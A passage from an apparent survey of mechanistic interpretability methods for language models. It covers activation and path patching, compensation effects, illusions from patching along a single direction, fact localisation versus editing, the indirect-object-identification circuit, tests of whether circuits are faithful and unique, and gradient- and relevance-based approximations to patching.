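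The result also depends on how many layers are restored at once. Meng and colleagues restored the MLPs of several neighbouring layers together. When Zhang and Nanda did the same, the highest effect was 1.40 times the sum of the layers' separate effects for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for groups of five and 1.59 times for groups of ten. Restoring the layers together may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them, or the layers may do something jointly that none can do alone. In either case, the highest effect for a group doesn't show that a fact is stored in its middle layer.

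These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and only tested patching from clean runs into corrupted ones. Every head that the swaps revealed in the name task belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had described, so the experiments don't show that patching is arbitrary. But a patching result is hard to interpret without knowing which corruption and metric were used, and two studies that differ in either may disagree even if neither is wrong.

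### Components that compensate

Patching and ablation can underestimate a component's importance if later components compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, comparing each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to that logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its value from another prompt and let later layers respond.

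McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removal should also deprive later layers of information. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

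Some of the compensation also came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer but lowered it less once the attention layer's contribution was removed. Together, the two responses offset about 70% of the drop in the logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. At that rate, replacing a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

The balance between the two responses changed with depth. At layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation, almost all of the response came from the MLPs. The name "Hydra effect" is a little misleading there, because the MLPs were suppressing the leading answer less, not supplying a spare copy of the missing computation.

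An earlier explanation for backup heads was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues rule this out as a full explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They speculate that training may occasionally damage parts of a network, making robustness to such damage useful, but they did not test this.

A small patching effect therefore no longer implies that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which would distort any ranking by effect size. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that compensation is usually incomplete, and that even 30% of a large effect tends to be visible. This seems fair for finding the main components of a circuit, but less reassuring for measuring their relative importance. The 70% figure for compensation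 is an average for whole layers, in one model and on one kind of prompt, and individual heads may have much better or worse backups.

Reversing the direction of patching, by putting clean values into a corrupted run, helps only partly. It removes nothing that a backup head would need to replace, but the late MLPs would presumably still offset part of the rise in the restored answer's score. The measured effect would therefore again be smaller than the component's own contribution.

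It can also be unclear what to call the cause of an answer. If head A produces the answer in a normal run and head B would have produced it in A's absence, the ablation correctly shows that the answer did not depend on A, even though A produced it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the philosophical literature on actual causation, which deals with such cases, might help. In a model audit, switching off a component that produces an unwanted behaviour may not stop the behaviour.

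### Patching a single direction

Researchers often want to change just one of the facts that an activation carries. If a direction in activation space represents the landmark, they can replace the activation's component along that direction and leave the rest alone. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+\big(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h\big)\,v$$

where h is the original activation and h′ is the one from the other run. To find v, researchers can use distributed alignment search, a method from the same group as interchange interventions. It trains the direction so that swapping it changes the model's answer in the intended way.

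Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warn that patching a direction can have the intended effect on the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), multiplies them by the weights 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so its output is x. The whole signal passes through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

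Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output. The patch uses the difference in the first unit to change the second, which affects the output, although neither unit transmits anything when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

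In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used the "John and Mary" task to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. Then they patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

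| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

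A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name. In the MLP, replacing one direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation did not have the intended effect. Most of the direction's effect vanished once the researchers removed the part of it that cannot affect the output. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, and the researchers concluded that it represents the order of the names and that the MLP direction is an illusion.

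Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the correct direction in the small network also fails the test. This is the direction of the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues themselves treat as the one that carries the signal. Part of that direction lies in the space that the output weights map to zero. If a researcher removes that part and repeats the patch from 5 into 1, the output is only 1.8, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

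This objection holds against using the test as a general rule. It is weaker against the MLP result, which is also supported by the failure of the whole-activation patch. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the labels in their small network are somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates gives the "illusory" direction the role of the third unit.

The patch creates combinations of hidden values that no input could produce, but this does not settle the matter either. For example, neither (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), the result of patching the third unit, occurs naturally. Each activation in a patched run may look normal on its own even though the combination is new to the model.

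Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2% of the answers amounts to finding nothing, so there was no successful explanation to debunk. They note that a 50% fall in logit difference can be trivial, as when a probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example doesn't fit this experiment, because the model's average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues observe that three such components together could change the answer.

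Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more persuasive. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that training on so little data can find a direction that produces the desired answer for that pair but shouldn't be expected to work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

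The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither treats one successful patch along a trained direction as enough evidence, and both find that the residual stream encodes the order of the names around layer 8. To avoid being misled by a result like the one for the MLP, a researcher can also patch the whole component. If that patch fails when patching only a part succeeded, the researcher needs other evidence for the part's role.

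*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found a similar problem with maps from a network's states to the states of an algorithm. Such a map can meet a strict formal standard, with interventions on the algorithm matching interventions on the network, and still be so entangled that it gives little insight into the network's behaviour. Interchange tests are therefore informative only to the extent that researchers restrict the map, because a flexible enough map can produce some of the match that would otherwise be credited to the network.

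### Locating a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to edit. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the vector for "Space Needle" retrieves "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The edits worked well, and they took this as support for their account of where the model stored facts.

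Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection between tracing and editing on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right, and measured the tracing effect for each at different layers. Then they edited each fact at different layers and scored how far the probability of the new answer rose towards 1. If tracing locates facts in a way that matters for editing, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects.

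Causal tracing effects were poor predictors of editing success. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But they also used other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the situation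 causal tracing creates. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

In Hase and colleagues' view, tracing finds where a run carries information about a fact, while editing tests where a change of weights can override it, which could be possible at many layers. They therefore do not conclude that the traces are wrong. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, we should expect edits to succeed at many layers, but their success can't confirm that the edited layer originally stored the fact.

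Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. Such an edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact before the edit.

The tests used short prompts about simple facts and two fairly small models, so tracing effect and editing success could be more closely related for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models. For now, a developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model has little reason to choose which layer to edit based on its tracing effect, and a successful edit is weak evidence that the trace found the right place.

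## Path patching and circuits

Patching an activation can change the output through any later component that reads it, so the result doesn't show which components passed the information along. Tracing those connections requires an account of how one attention head can affect another. Elhage and colleagues developed one for transformers without MLPs, starting from the same kind of matrix product as attention rollout.

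### How two heads combine

Suppose a head in layer 1 copies information from "um" to "is" in the Colosseum prompt, and a head in layer 2 copies from "is" to "of". With the attention weights held fixed, the pair acts like a single head with its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix:

$$A^{h_2\circ h_1}=A^{h_2}A^{h_1},\qquad W_{OV}^{h_2\circ h_1}=W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$$

If the two attention weights are 0.9 and 0.8, the composed weight from "um" to "of" is 0.72. The product of the two heads' OV matrices determines what information arrives. Each head reads and writes only a small part of the residual stream, so the second head may not read the directions that the first one writes. If it doesn't, the product of the OV matrices is zero, and nothing about "um" reaches "of" by this route, despite the weight of 0.72.

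Rollout computes only the first product, and it averages the heads before multiplying. With two layers of 12 heads, this weights all 144 pairs of heads equally, including pairs that transmit nothing.

Even the full product covers only interactions in which the second head copies what the first one wrote. The first head can also change the second head's queries or keys, and so where it attends. Elhage and colleagues found an important case of this in two-layer models and called it an induction head. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should continue with "athan". A previous token head in layer 1 marks the first "athan" as following "N". When "N" appears again, the induction head's query matches that mark, so the head attends to "athan" and copies it.

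In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, removing the composed-head terms made little difference, though they suspected that composed heads would matter more in larger models. The induction heads relied heavily on the previous token head through their keys. Multiplying attention patterns, as rollout does, accounts for composed heads but misses this dependence through the keys. An induction head's attention pattern shows which token it is about to repeat, but the previous token head's pattern doesn't show that its output will affect where another head attends.

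### Patching one connection

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure such connections. The method changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again. Hold every attention head at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the second prompt. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
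3. Record the receiver's input in this run. It may be a head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.
5. Measure the change in the output.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so the measured direct effect includes them. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on which components the researcher holds fixed.

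Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They use a small network with two layers and residual connections:

$$G(x)=f_1\big(f_0(x)+x\big)+f_0(x)+x$$

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples its input. For x = 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. The second input is 0, for which f₀ gives 0. Replacing the output of f₀ with this 0 everywhere lowers G to 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, a total effect of 8. Replacing it only where it is added straight to the output gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, a direct effect of 2. Replacing it only where f₁ reads it gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, an indirect effect of 6. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because both layers are linear, but they may not in a real transformer.

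Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use path patching to test explanations. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and feeds the second input to all the others. If the list is right, the output should not change. The explanation scores 100% if the output never changes, and 0% if the list does no better than declaring every path under study unimportant.

They applied this to the induction heads of a two-layer model with no MLPs. The simple account, with one previous token head and direct use of the other tokens, scored 28.2%. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6%, and letting the induction heads match a few recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also did something cruder, repeating any earlier token that tends to recur, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The simple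 account described the main idea fairly well, but it left out most of what these heads did on ordinary text.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known use of path patching is Wang and colleagues' study of the name task that Zhang and Nanda later used to compare patching settings. GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that isn't repeated. Across 100,000 such sentences, it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

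Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task and sorted them into seven classes. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Class | Number of heads | Where they attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
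| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | From the last word, mostly to one or both names | Take over if the name movers are missing |

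They found these heads by working backward from the output. The second prompt used the same sentence template with three unrelated names, so it had no right answer. They first patched the path from each head to the final residual stream, one head at a time. Only a few late heads had large effects. Patching the three name movers lowered the logit difference, and patching the two negative name movers raised it.

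They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". Next they made the S-inhibition heads' values the receiver and found four heads that act at the second "John", two of them duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Patching the induction heads' keys led to the previous token heads. Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys led to three more heads, which had blurrier attention patterns.

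### What the attention patterns added

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of models trained in different languages, calls path patching the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability at the time, but notes that path patching alone only identifies important heads. To learn what each head did, Wang and colleagues looked at attention patterns at every stage. The name movers attend strongly to the right name, which suggested that they copy names. The patterns also distinguished the duplicate token heads from the induction heads, which path patching had found together.

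Attention patterns alone could not establish a head's role, because name movers and negative name movers attend to the same name but have opposite effects on its score. Wang and colleagues tested separately whether name movers copy names, by passing names through each head's OV circuit. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

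The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51, but their attention patterns don't show whether they pass on the name itself or the place where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences and found that the heads send both signals, and that the position matters more. Outputs that pointed to the wrong name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while outputs that pointed to the wrong position lowered it to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit.

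The induction heads had the attention pattern typical of their kind, which usually copy the token they attend to. Surprisingly, the S-inhibition heads here used their output as a pointer to the first "John". The backup name movers took on their role only when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference then fell by just 5%, an early example of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues later measured in whole layers.

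Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not alone cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but a successful prediction about new inputs supports the circuit better than another measurement on the old ones.

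### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over the three-name sentences, but they left the MLPs on. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are switched off, so the 26 heads are not a full account of the computation.

Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that because F is an average, errors in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel out.

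Completeness is harder to satisfy. The circuit should continue to match the model after the researcher removes any set of heads K from both, so this score should be small for every K:

$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

There are too many sets to try them all. The gap stayed small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that chose heads one at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that the model can use when certain heads are missing. Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of the sets found by this search.

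Minimality requires every head to contribute. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% once some suitable set of other heads had been removed. This is a low threshold, and a few heads barely met it.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with about half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but removing heads at random easily showed that it was incomplete. A researcher who compared the two on faithfulness alone would choose the worse explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the three criteria conflict and that sometimes no circuit can satisfy them all.

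### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took many rounds of patching and interpretation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC treats the model as a graph of components and connections and works from the output back towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes the signal from the corrupted run and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The connections that remain are the circuit.

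ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand. This was a natural first test, but it used those circuits as the correct answers, even though the best-studied one had failed its own completeness test. ACDC also doesn't explain what the heads left in the circuit do.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced circuits without patching or a second prompt. They split each head's QK matrix into 64 simple parts and found that 20 or fewer, often two or three, accounted for a given attention score on Wang and colleagues' task. They could then check which earlier heads had written in the corresponding directions. The traces generally led back to heads that patching had already linked to the task.

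### Several circuits can pass the same test

A network can have more than one faithful circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't decide between them, because both have one node.

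Intervening on single nodes does distinguish the circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets B to 1, the network outputs 1. The A-only circuit has B switched off, so it wrongly predicts 0. The B-only circuit fails in the same way when the researcher sets A to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results correctly. This is a small version of the completeness test, and it shows why a circuit should have to predict the effects of interventions as well as ordinary outputs.

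Richer tests may still leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed every candidate explanation for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Several circuits matched a network's behaviour with no error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The paper also started from proposed algorithms and tested them with interchange interventions, and several different algorithms scored 100%.

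Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, so researchers compare circuits they have already found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two circuits nearly match the full model's performance but share few connections. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), earlier work found that different sentence templates for the task with Mary and John lead to systematically different circuits.

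Such differences could be harmless if the circuits were just different selections from one underlying computation. Some research supports this, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits were not interchangeable. It also cites evidence that faithfulness scores depend heavily on seemingly minor choices about how to remove components. An auditor can therefore treat a high faithfulness score as evidence that these components are enough to produce the behaviour under one kind of ablation, but not that the model uses these components and no others.

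### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that they differ from the circuits for other tasks. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, science questions and the task with Mary and John. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the components with either a gradient-based estimate of patching or relevance patching, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

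They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the components, and once with single MLP neurons.

| | Heads and MLP layers, gradient estimate | Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | Neurons, gradient estimate | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
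| Specificity: extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, but removing the circuit for one task, such as addition, hurt a different task about as much as removing that second task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific to a task, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. A preliminary test with features in one model gave results close to those for neurons.

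The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. For whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit). With the gradient estimate alone, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

These findings don't show that Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are general-purpose. Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads, while MLP layers made up much of Li and Subramani's circuits, and more than 90% of those found in the Gemma models with the gradient estimate. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP layers, so it is unsurprising that removing the shared components causes broad damage. But the results do undermine the common inference that a component belongs to the mechanism for a task because removing it ruins the task. Researchers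 can easily test that inference by also measuring the damage to unrelated tasks.

Some circuits use largely the same components across conditions. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied a three-stage circuit of attention heads that continues patterns such as "A, B, A" with arbitrary words. Gemma 2-2B got 17% of these right after one example and 99% after ten, yet largely the same heads mattered most at each stage regardless of the number of examples. Copying those heads' activations from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. The ranking of heads was much less stable in Qwen 3-4B. Wessel did not test whether removing the heads would harm unrelated tasks, so it is unknown how specific the circuit is to this task.

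### Training models to have smaller circuits

Circuits may be hard to identify partly because ordinary training does not reward simplicity. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a switch to every attention connection between two positions in existing models. They then continued training the models to switch off as many connections as possible while keeping prediction error close to its original level. Switching off a connection sets its attention weight to exactly zero, so no information passes along it.

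The sparse GPT-2 small used 0.22% of its attention connections, and the sparse OLMo-7B used 0.44% while keeping most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked components by activation patching and kept the fewest that preserved 90% of the logit difference. Copying a letter from an earlier sequence took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one, and most of those 9 had the clear pattern of induction heads. Across tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

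Sparse training also makes attention maps more informative, because a blank cell in a sparse model proves that the head moved nothing between those two positions. In an ordinary model, thousands of small weights may add up to something important. The researchers still needed patching to find which of the sparse model's remaining connections affected the answer.

A smaller circuit is easier to study, but it isn't necessarily unique, and Draye and colleagues did not test for alternatives. The circuit also belongs to the retrained model, and two models can make equally good predictions by different means. A developer who studies the sparse version but deploys the original would need separate evidence that both reach their answers the same way.

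## Faster approximations to patching

Wang and colleagues could test every attention head in GPT-2 small because the model has only 144. Exact patching needs a separate run for each activation, and larger models have far too many activations for that. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Patching every neuron in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, would take 2.7 billion runs for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

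### One backward pass for every patch

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects of all these patches from just three passes. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then makes one backward pass from the output metric on the prompt that would receive the patch. The backward pass gives the metric's gradient at every activation at once. The estimated effect of patching activation n is

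$$\hat{E}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{n(x)}$$

where x is again the prompt that receives the patch, x′ the one that supplies it and m the metric. If the patch would raise an activation by 0.5, and the metric rises by 4 for each unit of that activation, the estimate is 2.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four runs. For the GPT-2 XL example, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together and then split up only the important ones.

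Attribution patching uses almost the same formula as gradient × input, an older heatmap method, but it multiplies the gradient by the change in an activation between two runs instead of by its full value. Each score is therefore a prediction about a particular experiment, which a researcher can run to check it. Nanda recommends doing so for the highest-scoring activations. If an activation's score is too high, the check wastes one run, but an activation whose score is too low may never be checked.

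*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* used a separate run to test each connection. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaced those runs with edge attribution patching, a version of the estimate that scores every connection at once. For each connection, it multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

### Where the straight line fails

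Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation. Nanda compared its estimates with exact patching on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. The estimates matched well for the outputs of attention heads, for queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

Replacing the whole residual stream at a position is a large change, and straight-line estimates work best for small ones. Normalisation adds to the problem, as it did for gradient × input, because it makes the gradient close to zero in the vector's own direction, so the estimate misses whatever part of the patch points that way. Normalisation spoiled the estimates even for the residual stream just before the output, where Nanda had expected them to be near-perfect because little computation remains. One remedy Nanda suggested was to treat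 the normalisation scale as a constant, as Ali and colleagues did for heatmaps.

The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small seems to work as an extension of the token vectors. The model has only about 50,000 tokens, with nothing meaningful between them, so there is little reason to expect a linear approximation from one token to another to predict the model's behaviour.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching scores some important components too low. The first is saturated attention. When an attention weight is already close to 1, a small change to the key hardly moves it, so the gradient is near zero even if the full patch would bring the weight down to 0. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two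 extra forward passes.

The other cause of underestimates is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 1 to the metric directly and subtracts 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. To reduce this error, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

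Kramár and colleagues found that, in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching identified the most important components with less compute than the other shortcuts they tried, such as patching random groups of components. AtP\* did better still. The repeated backward passes helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. To check what the estimates have missed, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the low-scoring components and using the results to put an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

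### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took a different approach, with Nanda as a co-author. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$\hat{E}_{\mathrm{RelP}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\rho(n)$$

Here ρ(n) is the number by which LRP would multiply the activation to get its relevance. For GPT-2, the method differs from attribution patching only in that it treats the normalisation scale as a constant and replaces the slope of the activation function at each MLP unit with the unit's output divided by its input. In models whose MLPs multiply two signals, it also halves the gradient at that product. These experiments used no special rule for attention, despite the long debate about how LRP should handle it.

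Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, swapping the two names' roles within each pair. They measured the effects of exact patches in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and correlated these effects with the two kinds of estimate. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching.

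| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods did very well.

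The rise from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large probably overstates how bad the gradient estimates were. A few extreme values can dominate this kind of correlation, and in GPT-2 small Nanda had found the estimates badly off only for the first MLP layer. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from freezing the normalisation scale, which Nanda had already suggested without reference to LRP. The results were weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, although researchers most need a shortcut for large models.

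Relevance coefficients have no general advantage over gradients. Suppose a unit outputs min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3, the gradient is 0, while the ratio of output to input is 1/3.

| Patch | True change in output | Gradient estimate | Relevance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 × 1/3 = −1 |
| x from 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 × 1/3 = −1/3 |

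Most patches change an input by more than the tiny amount the gradient describes, but by less than the complete removal the ratio describes. The ratio is a natural choice for a heatmap because it describes what would be lost without the input.

Halving the gradient at a product has the same limitation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 4X by 5X when X is 3, so the product is 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient estimate of that fall is 360, and halving it gives the exact answer. If the patch instead lowers X to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8. The gradient estimate is then 12, so halving it to 6 makes it less accurate.

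Researchers had judged LRP, a heatmap method, by whether its scores added up to the model's output and by how the output changed when they deleted words. Neither test shows whether a score for a hidden activation is right. Jafari and colleagues could compare each score with the measured effect of replacing that activation. This comparison, more than LRP's theory, is the reason to use its coefficients for patching. A researcher can repeat the comparison on a sample of activations before trusting the scores in a new model.

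### Integrated gradients as a rival

Integrated gradients get both patches in the min(x, 1) example right by averaging the slope between the old value and the new one. From 3 to 0, the slope is 0 for two-thirds of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 1/3 × (−3) = −1. From 3 to 2, the slope is always 0, so the estimate is 0. However, each point along the way needs its own forward and backward pass.

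Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with ten-step integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They used each method to score features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained sparse dictionary finds and that often match human concepts. When they kept only the high-scoring features, the two methods gave about equally faithful circuits. When they scored single neurons instead, relevance patching did somewhat better. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

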